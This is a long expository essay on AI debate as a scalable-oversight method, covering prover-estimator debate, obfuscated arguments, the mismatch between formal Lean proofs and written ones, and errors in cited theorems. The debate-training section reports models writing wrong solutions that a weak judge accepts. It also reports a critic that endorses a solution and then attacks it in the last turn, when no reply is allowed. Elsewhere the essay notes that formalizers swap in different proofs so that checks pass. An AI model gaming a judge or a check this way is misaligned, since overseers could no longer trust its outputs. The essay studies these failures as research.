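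Soundness, the result for the estimator, needs neither assumption. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus an error that can be made arbitrarily small by using a larger estimator. A prover that answers half the questions wrong therefore earns about half as much as an honest one. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, so it doesn't have to solve the subclaims.

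Soundness is guaranteed only on average over many questions, so it may not hold for a particular theorem. The proof of this guarantee shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and it constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find an equivalent estimator without those answers. The estimator's size also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For a theorem split directly into 200 leaves, that factor would be 2⁶⁰⁰, so a large graph would need many levels of narrow splits.

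The estimator must also be able to use whatever the prover knows, which it does in the proof by consulting the prover throughout. In an online discussion of the protocol, people working on it said that if the prover were a stronger or very different model, it might make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. An argument with a planted flaw would be the obvious example.

### Why long proofs are unstable

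Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the errors are related. For example, if a claim needs the support of a majority of the published papers and two-thirds support it, then ρ = 4.

A theorem that needs all 200 of its leaves has ρ = 200. To see why, suppose exactly one leaf is false and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each leaf then has only a 0.5% chance of being false, but the proof always fails.

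A reader can be confident in every leaf of a proof graph and still have no good reason to believe the theorem. Suppose the reader is 99% confident in each of 200 leaves. If the leaves are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If they are not independent, it could be anything from 0% to 99%.

A correct proof of this kind could lose. Suppose the debate splits T directly into its 200 leaves, ignoring how large the estimator would have to be. If the designers set ρ to 4, an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 1/16. But a dishonest estimator can claim that T is false because one randomly chosen leaf is false. It then gives each leaf a 99.5% probability of being true, so the prover can gain only 1/200 from whichever leaf it picks. The estimator therefore loses less by lying than by telling the truth, and training would encourage it to lie.

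Setting ρ to 200 removes this incentive, because an honest estimator now loses only 1/40,000, while the lie still lowers the score by 1/200. But the debates no longer save any work. A prover defending a false T with one hidden false leaf would receive the same 1/200 in 199 debates out of 200 and lose 199/200 in the other. Telling the two cases apart therefore takes about 200 debates, as many as there are leaves. Narrower splits give much the same result. With two subclaims at a time, ρ is 2 and the graph needs eight levels, so it takes about 2⁸, or 256, debates.

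Correct proofs with many informal leaves can still win the debate, but they lose if the designers insist on much less work than reading every leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses for the sake of safety, because their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when the splits are unstable.

The protocol by Li and colleagues makes the same restriction explicit. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent wins immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and so never needs to know which subclaim is false. This protocol's guarantees are stronger because they hold for each individual question and make honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But for a theorem with 200 necessary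 leaves, the opponent would either win at once or pick a leaf at random, with a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false one if there is only one.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules would do much better if the only way to learn about leaves is to ask for a verdict on one at a time. With 200 leaves, a judge with an honest helper would need at least 160 verdicts to be right at least 90% of the time, both when all the leaves are true and when one is false.

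Their result applies only when verdicts are the sole source of information. They doubt that one could get around this with human judgement, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement. Mathematics has other sources of information. A proof that one leaf implies ten others makes ten verdicts unnecessary, and a kernel can settle a leaf without any human verdict.

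### Redundant proofs and formalized leaves

A second proof of each leaf would help a great deal if the two proofs failed independently. Two proofs that are each 99% likely to be correct would both be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the chance that all 200 leaves hold would rise from 13% to 98%. A second complete proof of T with its own 200 leaves would help much less. Each complete proof would have a 13% chance of being entirely correct, so the chance of having at least one correct proof would be about 25%.

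Redundancy doesn't improve stability in the formal sense, however, because the definition allows both proofs of a leaf to be wrong at the same time. ρ therefore stays at 200. Both proofs can fail together in practice, since two proofs by the same language model may rely on the same false lemma. When the designers announced the protocol in 2025, they said that an argument with enough independent evidence could always be made stable, using a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. They left open whether a human judge can tell if the evidence is independent.

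Formalizing leaves improves stability because once the kernel has accepted a leaf's proof, nobody needs to estimate whether that formal statement is true. If a project formalizes 180 of the 200 leaves, ρ falls to 20, and a reader who is 99% confident in each remaining leaf can give an 82% chance that all of them are true. But if the project has left the hardest leaves until last and the reader is only 90% confident in each, the chance is 12%, about the same as before the project formalized any leaves.

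Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly propose that future protocols could require Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. They give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on individual subclaims. In a partly formalized graph, debate might still help to weigh evidence such as numerical tests and specialists' opinions for a particular leaf.

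### The corrected theorem

A footnote in a July 2026 revision of the paper on prover-estimator debate states that the main theorem of the earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The old definition limited how much each subclaim's conditional probability (its probability given the answers to other subclaims) could change. The new definition limits only how much each subclaim's overall probability can change.

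Suppose an argument rests on 100 sources. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the others are wrong, it is almost impossible for half of them to be wrong together. But if each has a 1% chance only overall, their errors may coincide, and all 100 could be wrong together 1% of the time.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, which had stood for about a year, and are now coauthors. The acknowledgements jokingly thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, so he had apparently tried to formalize at least some of it. A complete formal proof would have been impossible if the old theorem was false as stated, but the footnote doesn't make clear whether it was false or only unproved.

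This was an honest mistake, not an obfuscated argument. The main result depended on the faulty node, which was a definition, and readers may be less inclined to check a definition than a difficult lemma.

### Barnes's reservations

After the protocol was announced, Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions recursively. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The revised paper keeps the title, but the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

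Barnes had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty she and Christiano described in 2020 was telling such arguments from honest ones that look the same. She did not think the new protocol solved their original examples.

One commenter suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that the problem was only one of completeness, and that the result should significantly change their views. The commenter also asked whether she doubted that the estimator's strategy was practical. The announcement had already conceded that the paper didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

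Barnes's reservation seems right for mathematical proofs. The soundness theorem is an advance because it shows that an estimator can avoid rewarding an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. But a reader of a partly formalized graph wants to know which theorems to believe, and the method doesn't show this because it treats long correct proofs like obfuscated ones.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could use what debaters know about a subject. Debaters who understand primality testing, for example, can quickly decide whether a lemma about it is correct. A protocol that took this knowledge into account could accept some long, unstable arguments. It would suit mathematics well, because specialists often have a good sense of which lemmas are plausible.

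Both sides wanted more experiments. Barnes favoured well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and thought researchers should aim for very high reliability rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Another participant proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. These questions are about the edges of a proof graph, not the truth of its nodes, but they would test whether debaters can find stable arguments about mathematics at all.

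### Training models by debate

In 2026, several groups trained language models by debate, two of them on competition mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to write solutions and to criticize them. The judge was a weaker model that could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy began to fall. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for longer. Training on the correct answers, which debate is meant to make unnecessary, reached 77.3%.

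In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a valid objection clearly. A subtle error in a research proof could easily take more than 150 words to explain.

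*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report from July 2026, describes the same weakness in a different pair of models. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in the main comparison the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, and their final accuracy was between that of models trained without a critic and that of models trained on the correct answers. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when nobody could reply.

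The researchers describe these results as signs of life. The plots come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than for the baseline. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, which gave it the last word and no incentive to be honest. In a proof graph, a critic like this would object to true leaves as forcefully as to false ones, so its objections would not help readers find the false ones.

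Neither experiment tests obfuscation. The debaters argued about whole solutions to problems they could often solve, and they never had to choose which branch of a large argument to examine. The judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues also ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with a false step and the right answer counted as a success, even though a reader of a proof needs to know about the false step.

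Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that on tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate beat a single model arguing its case only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. If this holds for research mathematics, debates about leaves that few people understand may need judges who are near-specialists themselves.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the most direct attempt to train prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. They started with a one-billion-parameter model and also tried models with three and eight billion. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and it often produced subclaims barely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

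Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them, not just to scale. Their evidence for this is weak. They list small models and limited computing power among the study's limitations, and training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. They also trained the estimator to match labels from other language models instead of training it on the reward the protocol specifies. They had no set of arguments with hidden flaws, and they recommend building one only after training is stable.

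## When the formal statement differs from the text

Once a kernel has accepted the proof of a leaf, debaters no longer need to argue about that leaf. But the kernel checks a proof of a Lean statement, while most readers rely on the sentence in the text that it is meant to formalize. Lean cannot compare the two, because the sentence is not part of its input. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example. If a translator mistakenly turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into a Lean statement that there are infinitely many primes, Lean will still accept a proof of it, because that statement is also true.

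A Lean statement is a *faithful formalization* of a sentence if it has the same mathematical objects, conditions and conclusion. A formal proof is faithful to a written one if each written step has a faithful counterpart in Lean that follows from the same earlier steps. An unfaithful formal proof may still be a valid proof of the theorem.

People use "autoformalization" for two tasks. In the easier one, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI system must find any proof that Lean accepts without placeholders or extra axioms. The written proof is only a guide. In the harder one, the system must translate the text, preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and proof. A blueprint node usually displays a written proof next to a colour that refers to the Lean proof. If the system did only the easier task, a green node means that the theorem is true, but nobody has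 checked the written proof beside it.

### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

In the earlier example of a cubic polynomial, the written proof used a wrong factorization. The user asked the GPT-6 Astra chatbot for that argument in Lean, but the chatbot used the right factorization and so gave a different argument. A faithful translation would have started by stating the wrong factorization in Lean. Since that claim has no valid proof, the translator would have had to stop there and report a false step.

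A formalization can also replace a correct written proof with a different one. In another test by Bastounis and colleagues, the theorem states that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof changes the basis so that A becomes diagonal, which turns the trace into a sum of squared eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof keeps the original matrix, writes the trace as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and uses the symmetry of A to turn each product into a square. This argument is valid and shorter, but the kernel has not checked the written proof's change of basis.

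Bastounis and colleagues attribute such replacements to how success is tested. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in the process compares the code with the text. When the written proof is wrong, the system can pass only by switching to a different proof.

### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down, and released a written proof and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found two places where they differ.

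The simpler mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The lemma starts with a smooth function F of two variables that is periodic in both and has average zero. It bounds the function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, along with that function's derivatives. In the text, bounding derivatives up to order m requires control of F's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires order m + 5, and related theorems elsewhere in the code require the same extra derivative.

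The difference comes from how each proof adds up a series. One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k. The count in the text then goes as follows:

1. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the wave for k no larger than about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Solving for the unknown function can enlarge that wave by a factor of up to about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ, which leaves about |k|⁻³.
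4. There are roughly r waves with |k| close to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a general result that leaves |k|⁻⁴ instead and requires one more derivative. The count in the text works, so the text's stronger estimate looks correct, but the kernel has checked only the weaker one.

The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must have the same velocity. The text bounds an integral by a quantity B that measures how much the two velocities differ in a region. The Lean bound also involves a quantity A that measures how steeply this difference varies, and neither bound clearly implies the other. Both proofs use Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The text relies on a published theorem about how these operators act on functions whose 3/2 power has a finite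 integral. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about square-integrable functions and an inequality that brings in A. In a blueprint, the published theorem would have been a cited leaf, and the kernel's check of the finished proof would not have verified it.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied in the same article that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the company confirmed the discrepancy.

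The order of events supports OpenAI's explanation. In a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, OpenAI wrote that its agents reached the proof on 5 September and that formalization then took 17 hours with a different model, GPT-6 Astra. In its code repository, the company also promises formalizations of the papers' "results", which is less than a line-by-line translation. But if the formal proof differs from the one in the paper, the kernel has checked only the formal proof, and people still have to check the 166-page paper. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

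Two mismatches are too few to tell how much of the paper differs from the code. Finding them took two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. GPT-6 Astra described each one in just over three minutes, but only after the researchers had pointed it to the right lemma or bound and told it they suspected a mistranslation. This suggests that a model could compare a whole paper with its code fairly quickly, although someone would also have to measure how often it reports mismatches that aren't there. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations too, but they have only done a preliminary check.

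### When a definition may refer to nothing

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can do the harder task perfectly. Their argument starts with a textbook that lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n and x₁, …, xₖ, for a fixed k of at least 9. Its author picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. He or she then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

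The equation is harder to translate than it looks. It holds for every number, but r exists only if N does, and for some polynomials every n has a solution. The theorem is that no program can decide for every polynomial in the list whether N exists, even if the program can look up correct answers to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Replacing the condition on n with ones that alternate more often between "for all" and "there exists" gives increasingly hard problems, with no upper limit.

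From this, Bastounis and colleagues conclude informally that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The precise version covers only a translator that always gives an answer, either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. Such a translator would have to solve problems beyond every level of a standard hierarchy that ranks problems by how many nested limits a computation must take to solve them.

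Lean can accept a proof about N even when N doesn't exist, because Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. With k = 2 and p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. In Lean, however, N is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the equation. A reader who doesn't know about the default value could easily miss the problem, because the Lean definition looks just like the one in the text.

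The theorem has limited practical force. It rules out a translator that is right about every text in an infinite family, but not one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and it gives no estimate of how often real texts cause trouble. Human translators can't decide every case either. A translator can also add "such an n exists" as a separate lemma with a placeholder. The hard question then becomes a visible informal leaf, which is safer than a silent default. Undecidability also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where the system had no incentive to follow the text.

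Reported failures have also had more ordinary causes. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry folder and concluded that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations preserved the original meaning. These are individual users' judgements of particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library, but they do show that a project can produce thousands of accepted declarations and still translate some books very poorly.

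### Mismatches in a mixed graph

If a proof is fully checked, a mismatch between an intermediate Lean statement and the text doesn't invalidate the theorem. Every Lean proof that uses the estimate from Lemma 8.6 uses the version with m + 5, and the kernel confirms that this version is enough. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to compare just the theorem's Lean statement, and the definitions it uses, with the text. Someone who wants to use the lemmas in other work has to compare their statements too.

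A mismatch is more dangerous where a checked node meets an informal one. The conditional theorem is about the Lean versions of the leaves, but reviewers usually read the versions in the text. In this invented example, the conclusion T rests on one checked node and one informal leaf:

| Node | Lean statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| T | For every natural number n, a set with n elements has at least n² subsets | checked, uses C and L |
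| C | A set with n elements has 2ⁿ subsets | checked |
| L | 2ⁿ ≥ n² for every natural number n | placeholder, with a page of prose |

The page of prose correctly proves that 2ⁿ ≥ n² for every n from 4 upwards. At n = 4 both sides are 16, and each time n goes up by one, the left side doubles while the right side less than doubles. The Lean statement, however, leaves out the condition that n is at least 4. A reviewer reads the page, finds no mistake and approves L, and the kernel has already accepted T. But T is false, because a set with three elements has only eight subsets, and 3² is 9.

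The page has no false step and the Lean proofs have no invalid inference, so a debater could find the error only by comparing the Lean statement of L with the page. The conditional theorem "L implies T" is still true, but it is useless here because the prose proves something weaker than L. Adding the missing condition to L would break the Lean proof of T and reveal the problem immediately. A prover could also refute L by trying n = 3, but an estimate with the wrong number of derivatives would be harder for a prover or reviewer to test.

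Whether a mismatch does harm depends on its direction and on which of the two nodes is informal:

| Where the mismatch is | Text stronger than Lean | Text weaker than Lean |
|---|---|---|
| An informal leaf under a checked node | safe | gap in the argument |
| A checked node under an informal node | gap in the argument | safe |

If Lemma 8.6 had been an informal leaf in OpenAI's project, the mismatch would have been harmless, because the text's estimate, which needs only m + 4 derivatives of F, implies the code's, which allows m + 5. If the code had assumed m + 4 and the text had proved only m + 5, there would have been a gap. But when Lean has checked the lemma and a prose proof above it relies on the m + 4 version, that proof assumes something Lean hasn't proved, even though the lemma is green. Neither of the two pressure bounds clearly implies the other, so a reader could not assume that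 their mismatch was harmless in either case.

If all the informal nodes are leaves with formal statements, a reader who wants to rely on T needs to compare only those leaves, T and the definitions they use. That means three statements in the six-node graph from the start, and 41 in a graph with forty leaves. LeanArchitect's automatic "done" mark on a statement doesn't replace this comparison. If a leaf cites a theorem, the text may also misquote that theorem.

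### Making the formal proof follow the text

Bastounis and colleagues argue that publishing a prose translation of the finished Lean proof would still require someone to confirm that the new prose matches the code and, if the aim is to validate the original, that its reasoning matches the original. For a reader who doesn't need the original argument, though, a careful account of the checked proof could be more useful than a text that describes a different proof.

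*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) links each formal statement to a step in the text from the start. A language model first divides a written proof into steps and draws a graph of which steps depend on which. A second model turns each step into a separate Lean lemma with a placeholder for its proof, and a third fills in the proofs. While proving a lemma, the third model can use only the steps that the graph lists as that lemma's dependencies.

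This restriction matters because provers take shortcuts. In one problem from the researchers' test set, an arithmetic sequence has first term 5 and third term 11, and the task is to prove that the fifth term is 17. The written proof works out the common difference in a few steps and then uses it. Without the restriction, the system produced correct, checked lemmas for those steps but didn't use them to prove the theorem. It derived the conclusion from the given terms and a general formula instead.

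Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate-level theorems with written proofs. They scored each step between 0 and 1 for how well its Lean statement kept the meaning of the text, and gave it zero if the code failed to compile or the step used the wrong dependencies. The best results for each method were:

| Method | Average score | Proofs in which every step compiled |
|---|---|---|
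| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without the restriction | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Translating the whole proof at once | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| Translating step by step into tactics | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The scores somewhat exaggerate the benefit of the restriction, because Cabral and colleagues assumed that the dependencies were right whenever the system enforced the graph and used a language model to check them otherwise. Even with the graph enforced, a prover can leave a listed dependency unused or prove a step by a different method from the one in the text. But the restriction also improved a measure that doesn't count dependencies. With it, 53.3% of steps passed both the test of meaning and the Lean check, compared with 42.8% without it.

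Lean statements often compiled without keeping the meaning of the text. About 94% of ProofFlow's steps compiled as statements before anyone tried to prove them, yet the researchers attributed failures in 38.9% of steps to the translation. So about a third of all steps compiled but did not keep the meaning well enough. A language model judged the meaning, so its errors affect that figure. Even so, if research-level blueprints had anything like this rate, comparing the leaves by hand would find many mismatches.

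Translating one step at a time can also expose errors that the chatbot repaired in the cubic example. Like Goedel-Architect, ProofFlow tries to refute any step it can't prove, and if it succeeds, it reports a fault in the text. It reported faults in 2.2% of 1,737 steps. One was the equation 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b), whose left side is three times its right side. Other reports concerned missing conditions or ambiguous wording. A proof of the negation establishes only that the Lean version of the step is false, so a person still has to check the sentence to decide whether the author or the translator made the mistake.

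## Results cited from the literature

A cited leaf involves up to three versions of the same theorem: the published one, the author's restatement of it, and a Lean statement. The leaf is reliable if the source is right and the author has quoted it correctly, but it supports the nodes above it only if the author has also applied it to a case it covers.

For about a month in 2026, a famous result rested on one such leaf. On 20 May, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on Buzzard's blog, Xena (2026), explains that the disproof builds its counterexample from a deep theorem in number theory that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized everything except that theorem, so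 its Lean code proved that the theorem implies the counterexample. According to the post, the missing part takes more than 100 pages to prove and needs large parts of class field theory, much of which nobody had yet formalized. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization of 1.2 million lines, about half the size of Mathlib, which a language model had written in three weeks.

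### Reasons to trust a citation

Mathematicians could believe the cited theorem before the million lines were available. One reason to trust it is that Golod and Shafarevich wrote it sixty years before the language model used it, so they could not have designed it to make this argument work. In the formal-logic construction by Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, the dishonest debater may invent any statement that helps.

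An author chooses which theorem to cite. If only one theorem in a thousand were false, a literature of ten million would contain 10,000 false ones. A prover that searches it for anything that closes a gap may pick a false theorem more often than chance would suggest, because false theorems tend to claim too much, and stronger claims are more useful. The reason to trust a cited theorem disappears almost entirely when one system writes both the source and the paper that cites it, as when two OpenAI manuscripts relied on a faulty construction in a third.

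Use by other people is also a kind of test, because if hundreds of papers apply a false theorem, somebody will probably derive a contradiction eventually. But people can use a theorem without reading its proof. In his slides, Commelin (2023) quotes Scholze as saying that study groups around the world were working on his theory with Clausen, but that all of them, to his knowledge, had stopped short of the proof that worried him. If one in a hundred authors who cite a theorem checked its proof, fifty citations would give only a 40% chance that anybody had checked it, and many papers are never cited that often.

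Errors also take time to surface, and time helps only if people are looking for them. An old paper with three readers may have had less scrutiny than a new one with a hundred. Even expert readers can miss a mistake. Scholze recalled that he once had a full proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, an important problem in arithmetic geometry, and that some top mathematicians accepted it before it proved to have a fatal mistake.

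An AI-written paper from last week has not been tested by years of use, and neither has a language model's summary of older papers, even if the papers themselves have. Buzzard had two models write an exposition from some classic papers on finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He read the exposition and noticed nothing wrong. He then sent it to Logos, whose formalization tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims by the next day.

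### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Is the published theorem true? | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The published theorem is false | no | a counterexample, or an attempt to formalize the proof |
| The theorem is true but its published proof is wrong | yes | a close reading of the proof |
| The author misquotes the theorem | yes | a comparison with the source |
| The author applies the theorem where its conditions do not hold | yes | a check of the conditions at each use |

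A theorem by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky is a well-documented case of a false published result. Around 1990, they claimed that a certain kind of higher-dimensional algebraic structure could represent every topological space up to continuous deformation. In 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem is false because these structures cannot represent even the ordinary sphere.

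Voevodsky recounted this in his 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Simpson had a counterexample but could not show where the proof failed, so other mathematicians could not tell which side was wrong. The doubts stopped people from using the theorem, but nobody publicly challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, who by then had strong reputations.

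Simpson was in a similar position to the honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the false step. The paper was short, though, so a determined reader could have checked it line by line. A Lean proof of the counterexample would have settled the dispute even if no one had found the error.

The same essay describes a false lemma that did more damage to Voevodsky's confidence. It was a key step in a paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that links algebraic geometry and topology. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed the mistake. Voevodsky found it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He replaced the lemma with a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check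 a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be correct.

### The missing tensor product in the theory of divided powers

A true theorem with a wrong proof is less dangerous in a proof graph than a false statement, because the nodes above a leaf need only its statement. For example, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, describe an error in a construction that Norbert Roby published in 1965. The construction belongs to the foundations of crystalline cohomology, which is used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

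Forming xⁿ/n! requires dividing by n!, which is impossible in some rings. Divided powers are functions γₙ that follow the same rules as xⁿ/n! even in those rings. For example, γ₁(x)γ₁(x) = 2γ₂(x), just as x · x = 2(x²/2). Roby wanted to construct the most general algebra with divided powers for any module M over a ring R. (A module is like a vector space, except that its coefficients come from a ring.) This algebra, Γ_R(M), is easy to write down, but it is much harder to prove that it has divided powers, because the same element can be written in many ways and the rules might give a different answer for each.

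Roby's proof needed to know what happens to the algebra when the coefficients change from R to another ring S. In an earlier paper, he had correctly proved that

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗_R M),

where S ⊗_R M is the module that results from extending the coefficients of M to S. When he quoted this result in 1965, he left out the tensor product on the right and wrote Γ_S(M).

The misquoted version is false when R is the real numbers and S and M are both the complex numbers. The degree-one part of the algebra is a copy of the module. In degree one, the left side is therefore M with its coefficients extended from real to complex, which has dimension two over the complex numbers, while the right side is M itself, which has dimension one.

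So Roby misquoted his own theorem, and this made the proof of a different, true theorem wrong. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a sound argument in an appendix to their book on crystalline cohomology, and Roby gave another proof elsewhere. The repair that Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández formalized starts where division is possible and works back to the general case:

1. Choose a polynomial ring S over the integers that maps onto R, and let F be its field of fractions. One can divide by n! in F, so the algebra over F has the ordinary divided powers xⁿ/n!.
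2. Build a free module L over S with one basis element for each generator of M. The algebra Γ_S(L) sits inside the corresponding algebra over F, and the divided powers restrict to it.
3. Pass from S to R. This gives divided powers on the algebra of a free module over R.
4. Map this free module onto M, and check that the divided powers are compatible with everything that the map sends to zero.

In December 2025, the Lean version was about 900 lines long and still assumed one proposition as an axiom. That proposition, which gives a basis for the algebra of a free module, is another theorem by Roby, who made the original mistake. The repaired theorem was therefore conditional on a cited leaf. There is no particular reason to doubt that leaf, but it shows how slowly formalization had reached this subject. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) states that, to its authors' knowledge,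 nobody had previously formalized even the basic theory in any proof assistant.

Arithmetic geometers mostly treat these constructions as black boxes. The appendix by Berthelot and Ogus summarizes in 15 pages what takes more than 100 in full. The theorem turned out to be true, so the geometers' trust was justified, probably because decades of use had tested its consequences. Such use is better evidence for a theorem's statement than for its published proof, so it gives much less protection to a reader who borrows a lemma from inside the proof.

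### Theorems used outside their conditions

In 1847, Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the Paris Academy of Sciences. He factored xⁿ + yⁿ using complex roots of unity and assumed that numbers in the enlarged system split into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already shown that this fails in some of the systems Lamé needed, such as the one for n = 23.

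Lean would have caught Lamé's mistake if the result he relied on had been a formal leaf with its conditions stated, because a checked node that uses such a leaf has to prove those conditions. The kernel can't catch this kind of mistake when the node that uses the leaf is informal, or when the leaf's Lean statement omits a condition, as in the earlier example of 2ⁿ ≥ n².

Conditions can also cause trouble when they are too strong. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had AI agents formalize a theorem from published physics papers that determines when two sets of matrices describe the same quantum states on a chain of particles. One can normalize the matrices in either of two ways, but usually not both at once. The agents' first version assumed both. Lean accepted the proof, but the theorem covered far fewer cases than the published one and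 could not support the rest of the argument. Human reviewers of the blueprint noticed the extra assumption, and the agents had to reorganize many earlier lemmas that used it.

Lu and colleagues also set up an automated reviewer that compares each Lean theorem with its source and sends the theorem back if its hypotheses are stronger than the source's. That check suits a theorem that Lean has proved. For an unproved cited leaf, the danger is that the Lean statement claims more than the source, so a reviewer would have to reject statements that do.

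### Reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to the 1980s

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. The Wiles and Taylor–Wiles papers total about 150 pages, but Buzzard (2026) estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the full proof takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages, so by that count more than nine-tenths of the argument is in the references.

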